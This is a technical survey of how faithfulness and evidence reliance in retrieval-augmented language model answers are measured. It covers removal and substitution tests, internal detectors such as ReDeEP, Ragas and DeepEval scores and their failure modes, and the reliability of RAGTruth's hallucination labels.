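Removing the retrieved passage seems the most direct test, since an answer that stays the same without it apparently didn't need it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares two versions of a model that answers medical questions with retrieved text. Training rewarded one version only for correct answers and the other also for being faithful to the evidence. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 74.56% and 75.12%. Replacing the retrieved text with irrelevant material lowered the first version's accuracy by 5.18 points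 and the second's by 16.62. Removing the text lowered the second version's accuracy to 54.63%.

The comparison shows that the second version needs its evidence more than the first does. *MedAgent-R1* also treats the small loss as confirmation that the first version largely ignores its evidence, but the 5.18 points count only answers that became wrong without the evidence. The first version may have used the evidence for many other questions, then answered them from memory once it was removed. Models can often answer this way. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant that groups can run themselves, reports that models answered 34% to 41% of its test questions correctly without retrieval.

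Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who gets a tan in sunny Rome. Under the usual "but-for" test, Rome caused the tan because she would not have tanned without going there. Now suppose she also visited a tanning salon. She would still have tanned if she had skipped just one of the two. The but-for test then implies that neither caused the tan, which is absurd.

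The same thing happens when a passage states the capital of Germany and the model would answer correctly without it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a score much like the drop that Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure, but subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. If the probability of "Berlin" is 0.99 with the passage and 0.98 without it, the score is 0.01, however much the model used the passage. The paper accepts a citation as faithful only if removing the cited text would change the conclusion, so a model that would answer "Berlin" without a source could not faithfully cite one.

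Two passages that state the same fact create a similar problem, even if the model has not memorized the fact. Removing one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the fact. An experimenter can remove both together, but only after noticing that they overlap. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds that deleting the question disrupts the output whatever the passages contain, so a removal test can attribute most of the effect to the question and hide the passages' contribution.

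Some philosophers repair the but-for test by changing the other cause first. If Alice had skipped the salon, she would have had no tan without Rome, so Rome counts as a cause. For a language model, the equivalent is to disable the memory and then remove the passage. Testing with fictitious documents approximates this, because the model has no memory of them. Another method is unlearning, which adjusts a model's weights until it no longer produces a particular piece of knowledge.

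So far, researchers have used unlearning mainly to study chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that deleting a step from the text leaves the same knowledge in the weights, so the model may reconstruct the deleted step. Tutek and colleagues therefore make the model unlearn the content of one step and check whether its answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) extends this test by measuring the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. The method could be adapted to retrieved passages, but it requires access to the weights.

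Even perfect unlearning would show only that the passage could have produced the answer. It would leave open whether the passage did so while the model still had the memory. A model might, for example, take the answer from the passage whenever there is one, use its memory whenever it has one, or take the answer from the passage unless that answer contradicts a firm memory.

| Test | Passage first | Memory first | Passage unless contradicted |
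|---|---|---|---|
| Passage gives Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| Passage removed | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| Memory erased, passage gives Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| Passage altered to Bonn | Bonn | Berlin | Berlin |

Only the substitution test distinguishes between these models, and it only separates the first from the other two. Those two give identical answers in every test, although one took "Berlin" from the original passage and the other ignored the passage. An answer that follows the altered passage is therefore good evidence that the model can and does use such passages, but an answer that doesn't follow it is ambiguous.

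The prompt can also change what removing a passage shows. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) tested models on 40 questions from SQuAD and allowed them to decline if the documents were insufficient. With the supporting passage removed, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash all declined every question under a plain prompt. The passage clearly affected whether they answered, but they may have only checked that it covered the question and then taken the fact from memory.

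### Reading the model's internal activity

Even if we can't tell these cases apart from a model's outputs, we may be able to do so from the computation that produces them. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt, using two components of a language model. Attention heads move information from earlier words in the input to the word the model is writing, and some tend to copy those earlier words. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of what a model learned in training.

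*ReDeEP* computes one score for each. For an attention head, it takes the tenth of the words in the retrieved text that receive the most attention and measures how similar the model's internal representation of them is to that of the new word. A high score suggests that the model is drawing on the passage. For a feed-forward layer, it converts the model's state before and after the layer into predictions of the next word. A large difference suggests that the layer has added knowledge from memory. The detector then combines the two:

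hallucination score = α × memory scores − β × passage scores

with α and β positive. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher passage scores, on average, in supported answers than in hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues also intervened. They added noise to the copying heads and amplified the layers they linked to memory, and this reduced the probability of supported answers more than the same changes did elsewhere in the model. These components therefore do affect whether the model writes a supported answer.

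Sun and colleagues compared their detector, *ReDeEP*, with Ragas on the same RAGTruth answers. They report AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The better of *ReDeEP*'s two versions scored 0.746 on answers from Llama 2 7B, against 0.729 for Ragas. The scores were 0.824 and 0.754 on Llama 2 13B, and 0.752 and 0.678 on Llama 3 8B.

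This comparison fairly tests how well methods predict human labels of support, but it doesn't validate ReDeEP as a measure of reliance. Suppose a model writes "Berlin" from memory and the passage also gives Berlin. The human label is "no hallucination". If ReDeEP correctly detected the heavy use of memory and flagged the answer, that would count as a false alarm. Even a perfect detector of reliance would therefore be marked down, mostly on answers where reliance and support differ.

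Later methods look for conflict between the passage and the model's memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a small classifier on a model's hidden states to recognise statements that contradict what the model learned. The classifier separates these from other statements well, but less well when irrelevant text surrounds them. Yu and colleagues run the model with and without the passage at every word and compare the predicted next words and the hidden states. They also measure how far the prediction shifts between the model's middle and final layers. Where the passage and memory conflict, they use these measurements to push the output towards the passage. On NQ-Swap, this raised the share of questions for which Llama 3 8B gave the passage's altered answer from 70% to 88%.

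Detecting a conflict between the passage and the model's memory doesn't show which one the answer relied on, because a model can register the conflict and then answer from either. These methods are also least informative when passage and memory agree. If both give Berlin as the answer, predictions with and without the passage are nearly identical, so comparing them is about as uninformative as a removal test.

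The classifier from Brink and colleagues is meant to measure reliance more directly, but they trained it only on answers with one possible source. When an answer could have come from either source, there is no independent label to check the classifier against. Internal methods may well be the best way to handle the Berlin case, but researchers can't yet check whether the results there are correct.

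### Reliance tests and support scores on the same answers

No published study appears to have used both a planting or substitution test and a claim-support score such as Ragas on the same retrieval-augmented answers. A simple design would be to score the original answers for support, alter the deciding fact in each passage, and check whether the answers that change to match the passage had originally scored higher than those that don't. The comparison would have to use the original scores because, if a passage were changed from Berlin to Bonn, any support check would give the answer "Berlin" a low score, and the two measurements would agree for a trivial reason.

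Deswal's experiment uses part of this design. For each question, it compares answers given the supporting passage alone, with irrelevant passages added, with the supporting passage removed, and with a contradicting passage added. A program checks the answers and cited documents without a judge model. Qwen2.5 7B handled 81.9% of the individual cases correctly, but got all four versions right for only 50% of the questions. Much of this gap comes from requiring four correct results per question, since a model that succeeded independently on 81.9% of cases would get all four right about 45% of the time.

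Under the plain prompt, Qwen answered 20% of the contradicted cases without mentioning the conflict, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 27.5%. With a different prompt, Llama answered "2008" when asked the year of the Sichuan earthquake, although a second document gave 2010. A typical support check would pass that answer because one of the supplied documents states 2008.

The closest comparison between a reliance test and judge models comes from outside retrieval. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested AI agents that analyse biological data files. For 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, they made versions of the data in which the evidence for the answer was intact, missing or reversed. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm what each version supported. They called an answer evidence-grounded if it was correct on the original data,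 changed or came with a warning when the evidence was missing, and reversed when the evidence was reversed.

Agents running Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without any, but only 41% of their answers were evidence-grounded. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the correct answer, the gene PECAM1, from the data file. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as the only option left, and the answer received full marks on the benchmark. Multiple-choice questions complicate removal tests in this way because deleting the evidence for one option leaves the evidence against the others.

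Zhang and Li then had judge models grade the same runs. Like the benchmark's own scoring, the judges could reward answers that ignored the changed evidence. However, the judges had the original answer key, which was wrong for the reversed data, so this isn't quite a test of support scores. A judge that compared the answer with the altered files might do better. Zhang and Li report that a judge focused on grounding fixed some but not all of the failures.

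They also tested whether memory was responsible. On ten questions about genes, they hid the gene names so that the agents could not connect the data with what they had learned in training. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, and much of their failure to follow it came from recognising the genes. The rise doesn't establish whether that recognition led them to ignore the data or to distrust it.

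## How claim-support scores such as Ragas are computed and where they fail

Ragas faithfulness is a popular claim-support score, and several other tools offer it or a close relative. Es and colleagues set out the procedure in 2023, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for both of the steps that need a language model:

1. The model receives the question and the answer, and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the answer.
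2. The model receives the retrieved passages and the list of statements. For each statement it writes a brief explanation, followed by a yes or no on whether the passages support it.
3. A program counts the verdicts and computes the score:

faithfulness = statements judged supported ÷ all statements

In an example from the current Ragas documentation, a passage calls Einstein German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. A system answers that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The first step splits this answer into two statements, one about the place and one about the date. The passage supports only the statement about the place, so the score is 1/2, or 0.5.

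Splitting an answer into claims lets the checker separate the correct half of a sentence from the incorrect half, but it can also introduce errors. If the model drops a word such as "not" or "only" while splitting, the checker judges a claim that the answer never made. For this reason, Yu and colleagues tell the model in their detector, RT4CHART, to keep negations, quantities, dates and expressions of uncertainty when it splits an answer.

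The formula is the same as in 2023, but users can now change almost everything else. Sample code from Databricks, which sells a data platform, runs the metric with GPT-5 mini. Users can also rewrite the prompts or replace the language model in the checking step with HHEM-2.1-Open, Vectara's small hallucination classifier. A Ragas guide includes a sample instruction, written for a related metric, that tells the checker to accept only what the text directly states. Under that instruction, a passage giving George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his album would no longer support the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. Version 0.4 also moved more than 20 metrics to a new programming interface, according to the Ragas migration guide. Two teams can therefore report different "Ragas faithfulness" scores for the same answers, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing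 the version, model and prompt.

The 2023 paper introduced two other scores. For answer relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer might be responding to. The score is the average similarity between the embeddings of those questions and the embedding of the actual question. It doesn't measure accuracy, so the answer with Einstein's wrong birthday would score well. For context relevance, a model extracts the sentences from the passages that could help answer the question, and the score is the number of extracted sentences divided by the total number of sentences. The library now offers context precision, which checks whether relevant passages rank above irrelevant ones.

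These scores, including Ragas, grade an answer after the model has written it and do not change it, although the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes faithfulness as a metric that "prevents" a model from making unsupported statements.

### Averages and single errors

Yu and colleagues illustrate claim checking with a customer who asks about the rules for a free trial. The company's documents say that the trial lasts 14 days and that eligible users may request one extension of seven days. Only new users are eligible, they must verify their identity first, and the extension applies only to the free-trial plan. The system's answer contains five claims:

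| Claim in the answer | Company documents |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users. | contradict it |
| Verification is not required. | contradict it |
| The free trial lasts 14 days. | support it |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension. | support it |
| The trial includes priority email support. | do not mention it |

The Ragas formula gives this answer 2/5, or 0.4. Yu and colleagues are stricter and count the whole answer as a hallucination if even one claim is contradicted or unsupported.

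Here both methods give the answer a bad grade, but their grades can differ for longer answers. If the system had added 15 correct details about the trial, the score would rise to 17/20, or 0.85, but the customer would still read that verification is unnecessary. The formula also gives every claim the same weight. An answer about a medicine with 19 supported claims and one wrong dose scores 0.95, the same as if the one error were the manufacturer's name.

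The score also depends on how finely the model splits the answer. The model could split the claim about the extension into three statements: the extension is for verified new users, it is available once, and it lasts seven days. All three are supported, so the score for the same answer would become 4/7, or 0.57. The strict rule avoids this problem because splitting a supported claim into several supported statements doesn't change its result.

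The strict rule also has a serious weakness. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. If an answer has 20 claims, all supported, there is a 64% chance that the checker would reject at least one and the rule would fail the answer. The average score for such answers would drop only to 0.95. An average therefore makes sense for comparing two systems over thousands of answers, while the strict rule suits deciding whether to show a particular answer to a customer, if the checker is very accurate.

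The claim about the extension shows how such a false rejection can happen. Its support comes from three separate sentences, but Yu and colleagues' program first compared the claim with two neighbouring sentences at a time, and no pair was enough. The program found the support only in a later step, when it read the full text.

### What the original test measured

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on WikiEval, a dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question from each page's introduction and answered it twice, once with the introduction in its input and once without. Two annotators, given the question and the page, chose the more faithful answer. They agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

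In 95% of cases, Ragas gave the higher score to the answer that the annotators had chosen. With only 50 pairs, the uncertainty range for this figure is roughly 85% to 98%. Agreement between the annotators, which is a separate measure, was also 95%.

Es and colleagues also tried two simpler methods with ChatGPT. It agreed with the annotators in 72% of cases when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, but in only 54%, barely above chance, when asked to pick the better answer. Splitting answers into statements seems to have helped this model a lot. The other two Ragas scores agreed with the annotators less often, at 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. ChatGPT often had difficulty selecting the crucial sentences, especially from longer passages.

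The 95% is good evidence that Ragas can rank two very different answers. Without the page, ChatGPT had to guess about an event after its training data ended, so the page probably supports few of its claims. Suppose the guess scores 0.1 and the answer written from the page should score 1.0. If the checker makes several mistakes and gives the better answer 0.6, Ragas still ranks the two correctly and passes the test.

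Developers usually have to score a single answer, which is harder than ranking two. If one of the answer's ten claims has a wrong date, they need to know that it deserves 0.9 and not 1.0. The WikiEval comparison doesn't test this because it checks only the order of two scores. It therefore gives no guidance on whether 0.8 is a good score or where to set a cut-off.

The pages also covered recent events, which ChatGPT could hardly have known about from training, so the answer written with the page would score higher on both support and reliance. We therefore can't conclude from the 95% that Ragas detects reliance. If the pages had been about the Apollo 11 landing, ChatGPT could have written a well-supported answer from memory too, and only a measure of reliance should then have separated the two answers.

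### Answers with no claims to check

*Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG* (Goh, Auner and colleagues, 2024) tested the default version of Ragas faithfulness on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial statements. The software returned an error instead of a score for 83.5% of the answers. Vendors' pages sometimes repeat this figure, which comes from a study by Cleanlab, a company that sells a competing detector.

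Many FinanceBench answers are bare numbers, such as "$2850.00" for a company's net working capital. Ragas often failed to produce any statements from them, partly because of how its code recognised sentences. The failure rate was 58.9% on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic, and 21.2% on CovidQA, but under 1% on PubMedQA and RAGTruth. Goh and colleagues then added a full stop to every answer that lacked one and used GPT-4o mini throughout. These changes eliminated the failures on FinanceBench and reduced the rate on DROP to 0.1%.

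The 83.5% failure rate therefore applies only to one 2024 version of the software and one type of answer, and a later version may handle bare numbers differently. Anyone who reports an average Ragas score should still report how many answers received no score. If a system answers 84 questions with a number and 16 in full sentences, and only the sentences get a score, an average of 0.95 describes just 16 of the 100 answers.

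Even with the errors fixed, Ragas hardly improved at finding wrong answers on FinanceBench. The financial documents are long, and the correct figure may not appear in them. To check a company's net working capital, for instance, the model may have to find the current assets and subtract the current liabilities. Ragas faithfulness was moderately effective on the simpler questions in PubMedQA and CovidQA. Goh and colleagues call any incorrect answer a hallucination, so these results concern correctness. Their own product came first on all four datasets in their comparison.

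In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, models answering financial questions scored higher on claim support than the reference answers used to judge their correctness. The developers computed both scores with their own judge prompts. The models averaged 0.82 to 0.90, which was 0.14 to 0.21 higher than the reference answers, so the reference answers must have scored only about 0.67 to 0.70. The developers interpret a positive difference as fewer hallucinations than in the reference. It seems more likely that some reference answers draw on information outside the supplied passages, or that the judge missed their support. On manual inspection, the developers found that the judge was sometimes wrong.

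A claim-support score doesn't penalize omissions. "The free trial lasts 14 days" would score 1.0 on the customer's question about the rules, although it omits the conditions for an extension. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways a model can fail to answer properly from documents. In its assessment, Ragas covers two of them: irrelevant information and claims that the documents don't support. Ragas doesn't cover missing information, wrong citations, or a model's claim that it can't answer when the documents contain the answer.

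### High scores with the wrong documents

As with the old blender manual, an answer that accurately summarises the wrong document should get a high claim-support score.

Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, ran into this problem with a system that writes reports for Dutch environmental inspectors. The reports cover pollution incidents at two neighbouring coke plants and cite the permit conditions that may apply. The conditions for both plants are in one collection and use similar vocabulary, so the retriever easily confuses them. Jurkevicius and Hsu tried four retrieval methods on 74 incidents, using GPT-5.1 to write the reports and GPT-OSS 120B to do the checking for Ragas. They computed faithfulness in two ways. The factual version checks the whole report against the incident data and the retrieved conditions. The legal version checks only the parts about permits,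 and only against the conditions.

| Retrieval method | Reports citing the other plant's conditions | Factual faithfulness | Legal faithfulness | Legal grounding (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only, three conditions | 29.7% | 0.806 | 0.542 | 2.75 |
| Embeddings and word matching | 58.1% | 0.816 | 0.577 | 2.47 |
| The same, with reranking | 47.3% | 0.791 | 0.591 | 2.61 |
| The same, with priority for the right plant | 0.0% | 0.827 | 0.653 | 2.98 |

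Factual faithfulness barely differed between methods, although the share of reports with a wrong-plant citation ranged from none to more than half. Scoring the same reports a second time could shift a Ragas score by up to 0.03, almost as much as the full range of factual faithfulness scores. Context precision stayed between 0.93 and 1.00 because it doesn't measure which plant a condition belongs to. Legal faithfulness was highest for the method with no wrong-plant citations but lowest for the method with the second-fewest.

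The last column gives scores from a judge model whose prompt included a check that the cited condition applied to the right plant. These scores rank the four methods in exactly the same order as the wrong-plant citations do. The two measures aren't independent, since the same judge also flagged those citations, using labels that Jurkevicius and Hsu had assigned to the conditions. Still, a model could detect the problem when the prompt included a check for it, so Ragas misses the problem because its prompts lack that check. A developer who knows how retrieval tends to go wrong in a particular collection can add a check for that error.

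### A high score with no documents

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o mini both wrote the answers and graded them, using metrics from DeepEval, another library for scoring RAG systems. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, but rose to 0.978 when the model answered without any.

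DeepEval's metric looks for claims that contradict the passages. With no passages, there is nothing to contradict, so nearly every claim passes. Some of the answers may also have been refusals, since the prompt told the model to say when its documents contained insufficient evidence. Answer relevance did fall, from at least 0.658 with passages to 0.287 without them, which was a sign that something was wrong.

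The original Ragas rule shouldn't have this flaw. It requires the passages to support each claim, so with no passages a competent checker would reject every claim and the score would be 0. But the same weakness in DeepEval can also raise scores, less visibly, when passages are present. A rule that checks only for contradictions accepts any claim a model adds from memory about something the passages never mention, such as the priority email support in the free trial.

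### Similar definitions, different scores

Muller and colleagues tested whether DeepEval and Ragas, which describe faithfulness in much the same words, give similar scores. They used GroUSE, their set of 144 small tests for graders. They wrote nine questions, mostly with passages from Wikipedia, and made 16 versions of each by slightly changing the passages or the answer. In one version, the answer distorts a fact from the passages. In another, the passages contain an absurd statement and the answer repeats it correctly, which tests whether the grader judges by the passages or by its own knowledge.

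Three people estimated what proportion of the facts in each answer was faithful. Ragas and DeepEval, both using GPT-4, passed a test if their score was within 0.2 of the average human estimate. This margin was generous, since no two annotators differed by more than 0.125 on the same answer. Both libraries still failed many tests, and their results differed substantially from each other.

In one test, a system explains the relationship between Pluto and Neptune, then adds an old theory about Pluto's origin and a remark about Neptune's moon Triton. The passages support everything in the answer, and relevance shouldn't affect a support score, so the answer should have scored 1, but Ragas gave it 0.75. Muller and colleagues attribute the lower score to the additional facts, which were faithful to the passages but irrelevant to the question.

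Muller and colleagues attribute the difference between the libraries to their prompts. The explanation that Bal and Puhan give for their result points to a more specific cause, at least in the version of DeepEval they used: one library asks for support and the other for the absence of contradiction. A third variant appears in Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, a guide to the monitoring company's own implementation, which describes dividing the number of contradicting statements by the total. Applied to the five claims about the free trial, the rules give the following results:

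| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with support (Ragas) | 2 ÷ 5 | 0.4, higher is better |
| Share of claims without a contradiction (DeepEval, as Bal and Puhan explain it) | 3 ÷ 5 | 0.6, higher is better |
| Share of claims with a contradiction (Datadog's description) | 2 ÷ 5 | 0.4, lower is better |
| One unsupported claim fails the answer (Yu and colleagues) | none | fail |

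The two results of 0.4 are a coincidence, and they mean opposite things.

GroUSE also shows why a grader can do well on one type of test and badly on another. Muller and colleagues compared two small judge models on completeness, which is whether an answer includes all the relevant information in the passages. They first measured how well each model's marks correlated with GPT-4's. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Prometheus 2 7B reached 0.51, and a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained on GPT-4's evaluations reached 0.57. On the GroUSE tests for completeness, however, Prometheus passed 42% and the trained Llama 82%. A grader can correlate well with GPT-4 by putting answers in roughly the right order, even if it often gives a perfect answer 4 out of 5. The GroUSE tests mostly use perfect answers and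 subtle errors, so a grader that is often off by a point fails many of them.

### Support scores against correct answers

Users often care most about whether an answer is correct, and some studies compare support scores with correctness. Li, Liu and Gao (2024), in *GRAMMAR*, compared the two on 198 examples from an engineering company, using a system built on GPT-3.5. They treated Ragas as a pass/fail test, so precision is the share of passing answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that pass.

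Recall was 92%, but precision was 19%, so about four in five of the approved answers were wrong. SelfCheckGPT, which checks repeated answers for disagreement, had a precision of 15% and a recall of 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that the system's answers often fitted the retrieved documents but didn't address the question.

The 19% precision is largely due to how bad the system was. The two Ragas figures imply that at most about 40 of the 198 answers were correct, so approving every answer would have given a precision of about 20% at best. The same grading method would have much higher precision on a system that is usually right. The results do show that a company can't treat a high support score as a sign that its answers are correct, particularly when it hasn't checked the retriever. Ragas may still have judged support correctly, because an answer can be faithful to an irrelevant document.

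### The comparison at Orange

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics from four libraries with human marks at the French telecommunications company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French from 479 internal documents, with reference answers and the text needed to produce them. They deliberately included 15 questions that the documents could not answer. Orange's system retrieved five passages for each question, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

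Two employees with expertise in language technology marked every answer from 1 to 5:

- 5: factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail
- 4: factual, but with useful information missing or too much that is unimportant
- 3: partly correct, or "I don't know" when the reference contains the answer
- 2: factually incorrect
- 1: off topic

The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.85, which Brabant takes as an estimate of the best an automatic metric could achieve. He averaged the marks and calculated how well each metric from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik correlated with the average.

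The four metrics named "faithfulness" or "hallucination" correlated only weakly with the human marks. RAGChecker's metrics that compare the answer with the reference correlated very well with them, especially the one that measures how much of the reference the answer covers. METEOR, an older metric that mainly matches words between the answer and the reference, also did surprisingly well, although many researchers consider it obsolete. Opik's moderation metric showed no correlation, as expected, because it looks for harmful content.

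The weak result for faithfulness is evidence against using it as a stand-in for overall quality, which is how Brabant tested it and how a developer without reference answers might use it. The result doesn't mean that the faithfulness metrics measure support badly, because the employees marked whether answers were factual and relevant, and the metrics had no access to the reference answers.

Brabant also examined metrics that grade only the retrieved passages. For comparison, he calculated how many of the words needed for each answer appeared in the five passages. DeepEval's contextual precision had a correlation above 0.5 with this measure, even though it doesn't use the employees' selected text. Ragas metrics that work without a language model did very poorly. They count the character edits needed to turn one text into another, which makes little sense when the selected text may be a single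 word and the retrieved passage much longer.

RAGChecker's claim recall measures how much of the reference answer appears in the retrieved passages. It doesn't use the system's answer, yet its correlation with the human marks for those answers was close to 0.7, compared with only 0.35 for the count of retrieved words. This result made Brabant doubt his own method. Good retrieval does lead to better answers, but he thinks it implausible that this alone explains such a high correlation. He suspects that claim recall also reflects how easy a question is.

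Brabant imagines a metric that measures only how difficult each question is. Easy questions tend to get good answers, so the metric would correlate with human marks, but it would be useless for choosing between two systems because it would give both the same score on every question. The experiment used only one system, so any high correlation in it could have a similar cause. Low correlations are more informative, and Brabant uses them to rule metrics out. The sample is also small. With 96 questions, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47. He therefore declines to rank the libraries.

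Brabant recommends testing at least two systems on the same questions and checking, for each question, whether the metric gives the best score to the system that people prefer. This cancels out the difficulty of the question. WikiEval already compared answers this way, but one of its two answers was produced without any documents. A more informative test would compare two realistic systems that both retrieve passages and occasionally make mistakes, and would have people judge support separately from correctness.

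## What the labels in RAGTruth record and what they miss

Many papers, including *ReDeEP*, test hallucination detectors on RAGTruth. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG dataset in which people marked hallucinations precisely enough to test detectors word by word. Any disagreement with the annotators counts as the detector's mistake, so a detector's score depends on how carefully the annotators read.

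### How the annotators worked

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, assembled 2,965 inputs for three tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Source text | Responses with a marked hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 989 | three retrieved web passages | 29.1% |
| Describing a business | 1,033 | Yelp data on a restaurant or bar, with up to three reviews | 68.6% |
| Summarising news | 943 | one article | 29.8% |

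Only the questions, a third of the inputs, come with retrieved passages. To make annotation easier, Niu and colleagues chose questions about daily life and kept only three passages for each. Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) each responded once to every input, giving 17,790 responses. For questions, the prompt included instructions to answer strictly from the passages and to decline if the answer wasn't there.

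The annotators came from a professional vendor, earned $25 an hour and had degrees in English, communications or related fields. For each input, they saw the source text and all six responses on one page. They highlighted the words at fault and chose one of four types:

- Evident conflict: the article reports that most of 500 injured people reached Kathmandu by road, but the summary has them airlifted.
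- Subtle conflict: a reviewer struggled to find a table because the restaurant is always crowded, but the description places the restaurant in a crowded area.
- Evident baseless information: the data list takeaway, and the description adds delivery.
- Subtle baseless information: the recipe says to stir in onions, and the answer makes them cooked onions.

One question was about preparing for an ultrasound. According to the passage, 3D scans are best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model generated the advice to book between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures", and the annotators marked this as an evident conflict.

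Two annotators labelled each response independently, with a third review when they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Niu and colleagues don't report kappa, but one can estimate it for the responses. Since 43.1% of responses contain a marked hallucination, two annotators who each marked that share at random would agree about 51% of the time. Agreement of 91.8% then gives a kappa of about 0.83, which is high by the usual conventions, though the annotators could still have made the same mistakes.

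The hallucinations are very unevenly spread across the models. GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 answers to questions, and Llama 2 7B in 510. The Llama and Mistral models together wrote about 93% of the hallucinated answers, so a detector trained on RAGTruth could do fairly well by recognising those models' style without checking the answers against the passages. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that such artefacts may correlate with the labels. It also points out that each response is one random sample, and that the same model might answer the same prompt without hallucinating most of the time.

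### True statements that count as hallucinations

Niu and colleagues told annotators to mark information that the source text doesn't mention as a hallucination, even if it may be true. For example, a model hallucinates under this rule if it names a local official whom the article doesn't name, or says that a restaurant takes credit cards when the data don't mention payment. They justify the rule by noting that models often get such details wrong, partly because the models' knowledge is out of date, and that RAG applications don't usually allow unsupported facts.

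The annotators gave these spans an extra tag, so researchers who prefer a different rule can leave them out. The tag covers 13.5% of all marked spans and about 29% of those in answers to questions. Another tag covers a problem with the Yelp data, where "null" in a field means unknown. Models often treated it as "no", and the annotators marked the resulting statements as baseless. These statements make up 59% of GPT-4's marked spans in the business descriptions, so its hallucination rate there depends heavily on how null fields are interpreted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses RAGTruth's detailed labels to score 45 measures of model uncertainty on the same responses while changing only the definition of an error.

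However hallucination is defined, these labels don't record whether a model relied on the passages, because the annotators worked from the same texts as a judge model. In the ultrasound answer, the model almost certainly took "between 20 and 32 weeks" from the passage, but it got a hallucination label because it attached the detail to the wrong advice. A model that wrote "between 24 and 30 weeks" from memory would not have got one. The tag for possibly true statements comes closest to recording the use of memory, since a true detail that the passages lack probably came from training. However, like RAGChecker's self-knowledge score, it misses remembered facts that the passages also contain.

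### The first detector scores

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs, with 2,700 responses, to test detectors. These were the results for whole responses:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt | 37.1% | 92.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.7% | 71.9% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |

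GPT-4 Turbo flagged nearly every response that the annotators had marked as containing hallucinations, but they had found none in more than half of the responses it flagged. When it had to identify the exact hallucinated words, its precision was only 18.4%. The models tested are now far out of date, but their scores supported the view that prompted judges produce too many false positives and that a small trained model does better.

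However, the trained model had the advantage of learning from the same annotators whose labels it later had to predict, so it could also learn what they tended to leave unmarked. GPT-4 Turbo had only a short prompt, which didn't quite match the annotators' definitions. Their fourth type of hallucination includes details that a model inferred from the source, while the prompt exempted information "inferred from" the source. GPT-4 Turbo still flagged far more, even with this more lenient instruction. Either many of its flags were wrong, or the annotators had missed many hallucinations.

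### Two rounds of relabelling

Later annotators found many more hallucinations in the same responses. Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) is a new annotation of 408 answers and summaries from the test set. Yu and colleagues, who built the detector RT4CHART, report that two annotators independently reviewed each response and that the number of spans marked as hallucinations rose from 86 to 865.

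The tenfold rise in marked spans starts from an unusually low base. The 408 responses originally averaged 0.21 marked spans, about half the average for answers and summaries in RAGTruth as a whole. Span counts also depend on how finely annotators divide a faulty passage, so the number of bad answers may not have risen tenfold.

Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 responses from the test set, covering all three tasks, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first judged each response, and its verdict disagreed with the original annotation in 1,546 cases (58%). Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed those cases and settled their differences by discussion. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing and the new labels include at least one hallucination. In the other 870, the original annotators had already marked something.

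The number of hallucinated responses rose by a factor of 1.68. If no response lost its hallucination label, the share of hallucinated responses rose from about 37% to about 62%, and about 40% of the responses that had looked clean contained a hallucination.

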